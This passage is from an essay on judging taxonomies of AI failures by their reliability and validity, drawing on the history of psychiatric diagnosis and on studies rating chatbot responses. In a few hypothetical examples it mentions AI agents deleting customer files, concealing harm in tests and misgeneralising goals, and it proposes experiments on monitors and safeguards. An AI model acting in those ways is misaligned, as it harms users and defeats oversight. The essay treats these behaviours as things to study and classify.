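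## If experts agree, are the categories real?

Suppose that in the final round, experts from several communities, using only the definitions, nearly always agree on which category each new card belongs in. The taxonomy is then reliable, but it may not be valid, because validity also requires the categories to capture real and useful differences between cases.

Experts can agree because of their shared background, even if their categories don't match real differences between the cases. Like the clinicians who sorted disorders for the ICD-11, they may have learned their categories from the same texts. Recruiting sorters from different communities reduces this problem, but even those sorters have probably read the same news stories about the Uber crash.

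A precise codebook can also produce agreement on an arbitrary category. Critch and Russell's example, whether the day of the month is a prime number, would give a kappa close to 1. The problem can be less obvious in real codebooks. Suppose annotators keep disagreeing about which cases are structural, so the researchers add a rule that a case is structural if the report names at least three organisations. Agreement would rise because organisations are easy to count, but the category would mostly measure how thorough the journalist was.

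### Why reliability still matters

If people can't apply a category consistently, nobody can use it for counts, comparisons or rules, however real the difference behind it.

Classification errors distort incident counts first. Suppose 10% of incidents are truly structural and annotators correctly judge whether an incident is structural 75% of the time. They will label 30% of incidents as structural, and three quarters of those labels will be wrong. If the true share then doubles to 20%, the labeled share rises only to 35%.

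Mislabelling also makes differences between the categories look smaller. Suppose more varied training prevents 80% of inner failures and 20% of outer ones, and the two kinds are equally common. With the same annotators, a quarter of the failures labelled "inner" are really outer, and vice versa, so varied training seems to prevent 65% of inner failures and 35% of outer ones. The difference shrinks from 60 points to 30. If two such annotators make their mistakes independently, kappa between them is 0.25. In this simple case, the apparent difference is always the true difference multiplied by the square root of kappa.

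Rules suffer most, because mistakes about individual cases don't average out.

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), which tested the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, makes the stronger claim that there can be no validity without reliability. That is true when agreement is no better than chance. But in the example above, a kappa of 0.25 still leaves half of a real difference, which a large enough study would find. The paper also accepts that reliability is possible without validity. Clinicians can reliably identify a fever, but patients with a fever don't all have the same disease.

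### Fifty years of psychiatric diagnosis

In 1970 the psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze complained that diagnostic schemes rested largely on a priori principles instead of systematic studies. They proposed five ways to validate a diagnosis: clinical description, laboratory studies, criteria for excluding other disorders, follow-up of patients over time, and studies of whether the disorder runs in families. They used these to argue that schizophrenia with a good prognosis is a different illness from ordinary schizophrenia, not a mild form of it. *The DSM validation method and its decision points* (Rodríguez Puente, 2026) explains that they meant the process to be a loop, in which researchers would rewrite the description if patients with the same diagnosis turned out very differently.

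Reliability improved first. Under the first two editions of the DSM, agreement on major diagnoses was usually only fair or poor. DSM-III, published in 1980, gave clinicians explicit criteria for each disorder, though its developers did not apply Robins and Guze's method systematically. In Spitzer, Forman and Nee's *DSM-III field trials* (1979), kappa for the main diagnoses of 281 adults was 0.78 when two clinicians shared an interview and 0.66 when they interviewed separately. Clinicians in a joint interview hear the same answers, so some of the disagreement in separate interviews probably came from different evidence rather than different ideas of the categories.

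The DSM-5 trials used only separate interviews. At 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada, two clinicians saw the same patient on different occasions without knowing any earlier diagnosis. These are some of the results:

| Diagnosis | Kappa, sites combined | Range across sites |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.80 |
| Autism spectrum disorder | 0.69 | 0.66 to 0.72 |
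| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Major depressive disorder, adults | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.42 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one site |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, adults | 0.00 | −0.04 to 0.19 |

The figures for one Houston site show what these kappas mean in practice. They imply that when one clinician diagnosed PTSD, the other did so about 82% of the time. For major depression, the second clinician agreed about 52% of the time, compared with the 36% expected by chance.

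The trials' report describes a kappa of 0.40 to 0.59 as "good", although most of that range is moderate on Landis and Koch's scale. Before the results came out, the letter *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* objected to lowering the threshold in this way, noting that researchers who studied skin lesions in children had described a reliability of 0.39 to 0.43 as poor.

The criteria for major depression hadn't changed since the previous edition, so new wording can't explain its result. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, attributes it to the breadth of the criteria, which cover both gravely disabled patients and many people who never seek treatment. The trials' report adds that many patients had several disorders. If one clinician diagnoses PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder, while another thinks PTSD accounts for all the symptoms, they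 agree about PTSD and disagree about the other three. Annotators of AI incidents could easily disagree in the same way. One might label the Uber crash both an accident and structural, while another decides that "structural" covers everything.

The fall from 0.66 in 1979 to 0.28 for depression doesn't show that psychiatrists had become worse at agreeing. The older figure covers all the main diagnoses together, with many rare disorders combined into larger groups. The DSM-5 trials also deliberately included patients with several disorders or unclear symptoms. Even within these trials, kappa for bipolar I disorder was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. A single good result for an AI taxonomy may therefore not carry over to another group of annotators or another database.

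In the year these results appeared, Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, wrote that the strength of every edition of the DSM had been its reliability, but that it lacked validity. Scientific American's *Psychiatry in Crisis!* quotes him comparing it to a medical system that classified diseases by the nature of chest pain or the quality of fever. His claim about reliability was generous, given the results for depression.

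### Validity and utility

In *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Kendell and Jablensky (2003) distinguish whether a category is real from whether it is useful. They consider a category based on symptoms valid only if there is a "zone of rarity" around it, meaning that few patients fall between it and neighbouring disorders or normality. A category based on something more fundamental, such as the extra chromosome in Down's syndrome, is valid if that feature clearly separates it from similar conditions. It can still be valid if there are a few intermediate cases, such as people who have only part of the extra chromosome.

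A diagnosis has utility if it provides information about prognosis and likely treatment outcomes, or suggests testable claims about causes. Utility comes in degrees and depends on the user. The concept of schizophrenia may be invaluable to a practising psychiatrist but of little use to a criminal lawyer. Kendell and Jablensky concluded that there was little evidence for the validity of most psychiatric diagnoses, though many were very useful. They attributed the lack of evidence partly to how few people had done studies that could find a zone of rarity.

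Researchers could look for a natural boundary between accident and misuse by rating a large random sample of incidents on culpability, from deliberate intent to harm that nobody could have foreseen. If the incidents form two clusters with few between them, the distinction follows a natural boundary. If they are spread evenly, as Krueger's objection suggests, the boundary is an arbitrary convention, even if people agree perfectly on where to draw it. The sample would need to be chosen carefully, because journalists may prefer stories with an obvious villain or an obvious blunder, which would create a gap in the database that doesn't exist among actual incidents.

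Some disputed boundaries in medicine are conventions too. Blood pressure varies continuously, so doctors have to choose where hypertension begins, but that isn't a reason to stop treating it.

### When low agreement is informative

Low agreement often means that a definition is vague, but it can also mean that experts have clear but conflicting standards. This seems to have happened when Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate chatbot responses to mental-health prompts.

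The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales and discussing practice examples. Each then rated the responses on eight factors, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which for a single rater is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and the guidelines they used class anything below 0.40 as poor.

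The lowest value was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", or how clearly the chatbot explained its limits. Expert C gave 92% of responses a score of 2 out of 5. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that expert A gave a 4. In interviews afterwards, C said that a response deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy. Either rule is easy to follow, and two people using the same one would probably agree.

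Expert A generally put avoiding harm first, B cared most about whether a response would get someone to seek help, and C cared most about whether it suited the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues doubt that further discussion would help, because one expert would have to give up a defensible view, and agreement after a long discussion might only be conformity. They recommend asking experts to state their framework before rating and reporting the ratings separately for each framework.

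The evidence for conflicting standards is strong for boundaries but weaker elsewhere. Only three experts rated the responses, each representing one framework, and they were interviewed after the ratings, so they may have been rationalising their scores. No expert rated a response twice, so the study doesn't show how consistently each applied their own standard. The paper also calls C the strictest rater overall, partly because C gave the highest scores for severity and likelihood of harm. But it describes 5 as the best score on every factor, which would mean C thought the responses were less harmful than the other experts did.

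For a taxonomy, low agreement is most informative when the same people disagree in the same direction across cases, and when their stated principles predict how they will sort the cards. Organisers can test this by collecting the principles before the sort and repeating some cards a few weeks later. If two clear rules conflict, annotators could record the facts each rule depends on, such as whether the chatbot said it was an AI and whether it suggested professional help. Adopting C's rule in the codebook would also produce agreement, but it wouldn't show that C was right.

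*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) warns that agreement on a score doesn't settle whether the metric captures the intended concept. ImpactBench measures how AI models affect their users, with an automated judge that decides whether simulated conversations show particular good or bad behaviours. The judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83% of the cases reviewed, with a kappa of 0.67. But when experts assessed whether the example conversations adequately tested what each metric was meant to measure, they answered yes in only 20 of 33 assessments, were uncertain in ten and answered no in three. The experts also agreed less with each other than the 83% suggests. On the four metrics that several of them reviewed, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.12 to 0.54.

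### Evidence beyond sorting

Psychiatrists can now check a diagnosis against evidence other than expert agreement. DSM guidelines list eleven kinds, including risk factors, biological markers, the course of the illness and response to treatment. *A Critical Overview of the Validity of the Current Concept*, a review of bipolar disorder, states that such evidence counts only if it is independent of the definition. Similarly, if a taxonomy defines outer misalignment as whatever a better reward would fix, finding that better rewards fix it is not evidence that the category is real.

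Four of these checks have close equivalents for AI failures.

An experiment with the video game CoinRun could test whether two categories in the seven-part taxonomy of misalignment have different causes. The two are perfect-correlate failures, in which the AI learns a stand-in for the true objective, and overfit failures, in which its goals don't carry over to new situations. Varied training might help with both, so researchers would test two kinds of variation separately. For one set of agents, they would move the coin in a few training levels without increasing the number of levels. For another, they would add many new levels but leave every coin at the right-hand end. If the first change fixes only the failures that experts had called perfect-correlate, and the second fixes only those they had called overfit, the categories have different causes. If both changes work equally well on both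 kinds, the taxonomy probably has one category too many.

Misuse and misalignment are more likely to be separate categories if some safeguards work on one and not the other. To test this, researchers could build a set of simulated incidents of both and add one safeguard at a time. Checks on users' identities should prevent many cases of misuse and almost no misalignment. A monitor that stops an agent before it deletes files may prevent both, but that wouldn't make them the same problem. *Diagnosis and Classification* (2021) describes the mistake of inferring a disorder's cause from a successful treatment, which psychologists call *ex juvantibus* reasoning.

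One test of whether the categories are real is whether they predict new cases. Robins and Guze's colleagues placed great importance on follow-up, and Guze co-wrote a textbook asserting that "diagnosis is prognosis". Google DeepMind's scheme distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by whether the system knew it would cause harm. Experts could apply these two labels to harmful code that AI agents wrote in one set of tests. Other researchers, without seeing the labels, would then give the same agents new tasks in which harm was easier to hide. If the labels are valid, agents labelled misaligned should cause and conceal harm more often in the new tasks than "mistaken" agents that failed equally often in the first set. If they don't, a count of past failures would be just as useful as the labels.

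Categories may become less useful as AI systems change. Google DeepMind's definition of misuse depends on what the user wants, which is fairly easy to apply when the user is a person typing into a chatbot. It is harder to apply when one company's AI agent gives instructions to another's, because a sorter has to decide whether the "user" is the first agent or someone several steps behind it. To check whether the category still works, organisers could keep its definition fixed and have new sorters apply it each year to a random sample of recent cases. More cards under "fits none", lower agreement between sorters, or the failure of predictions that used to succeed would suggest that the category has become less useful.

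Psychiatric categories have failed such checks. According to *Clusters, lines and webs*, the ICD-11 dropped the traditional subtypes of schizophrenia because there was too little evidence that they predicted outcomes or responses to treatment. Clinicians now rate six kinds of symptom by severity instead. The DSM's publisher plans to make the next version a "living document" with regular updates, according to Psychiatric Times' *A New and Improved DSM?* (2026). Frequent updates would suit AI taxonomies even better, but they make trends harder to follow unless someone also reclassifies the old cases.

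The checks can also conflict. Rodríguez Puente describes two rival ways of dividing schizophrenia into subtypes. One had better reliability and did better in follow-up studies, while the other gave diagnoses that were more stable over time and ran more strongly in families. More data of the same kind wouldn't have settled which to prefer, because the choice depended on which evidence mattered most. The DSM guidelines give priority to six kinds of evidence but don't explain why. An AI taxonomy might similarly predict incidents well but be a poor guide to fixing them. Its developers should decide which kinds of evidence matter most before they see the results, and explain their choice.

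Much of this evidence doesn't exist yet for most AI categories, and authors could say so. *Bodily distress syndrome* assesses a proposed diagnosis for unexplained physical symptoms and includes a table of checks with the studies that support each one. For family studies and biological correlates, the entry is "No studies found". A similar table for "structural risk" or "inner misalignment" would be short, but it would show researchers where to start.

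### Is it enough for a taxonomy to serve its purpose?

Someone might object that a taxonomy of AI risk is a tool, like the sections of a library, and that its categories don't need to exist in nature any more than "travel writing" does. Shah and colleagues, who grouped risks by remedy, take roughly this position.

This is a good but limited defence, and Kendell and Jablensky would accept most of it. But the claim that a taxonomy is useful is factual and can be tested. If a taxonomy is supposed to help engineers fix failures, researchers could give 50 engineers the same failure reports, include category labels for a randomly chosen half of the engineers, and compare how many faults each group fixes in a day. If it is supposed to help a regulator decide which incidents to investigate, the regulator could check whether the categories pick out the incidents that later prove serious. Researchers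 can defend a taxonomy by its purpose only if they say what that purpose is and what failure would look like.

People also tend to mistake useful categories for explanations. Kendell and Jablensky describe how a diagnosis becomes "reified" once it is in general use, meaning that people start to treat it as a thing that causes the symptoms, despite warnings in the manual. In AI, an investigator might write that an agent deleted a customer's files "because of misalignment", when the word only means that the agent knowingly did something its developers didn't want. The investigator would still need to find out why it did so. Kendell and Jablensky therefore objected when journals and funders insisted on official definitions that nobody had shown to be valid, because researchers who must use a definition can't easily discover its faults.

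Categories can overlap and still be valid or useful. Chronic bronchitis, emphysema and asthma share many symptoms, and doctors often diagnose two or three of them in the same patient. They are still distinct conditions, because excess mucus, enlarged air spaces and variable narrowing of the airways are different problems. Similarly, "somebody wanted the harm" and "competition led the company to skip a safety test" are different facts that can both be true of one incident. ImpactBench's three broad domains (psychological, physical and social) overlap by design, since one behaviour can affect a person in several ways.

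Forcing each case into one category can raise agreement but lose information. Under DSM-III's strict hierarchy, a more serious disorder, such as schizophrenia, overrode a less serious one, such as an anxiety disorder. A large population study showed how much useful clinical information this discarded, and later editions removed many of the exclusions. A codebook for AI incidents could have a similar rule that any case involving malicious intent counts only as misuse. Annotators would find the rule easy to follow, but if a hacker got into a system because the company had rushed its release, the database would not record the rushed release.

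Heavy overlap between two categories can mean that raters aren't distinguishing them. In Jafari and colleagues' study, psychiatrists' ratings of the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91. A disastrous outcome can be very unlikely, but the psychiatrists seem to have rated both from a single impression of risk. If annotators tick "accident" and "structural" for nearly all the same incidents, the taxonomy's developers should find out whether the two really occur together that often or whether the annotators can't tell them apart. Having annotators label a few made-up cards with only one of the two features would show which.
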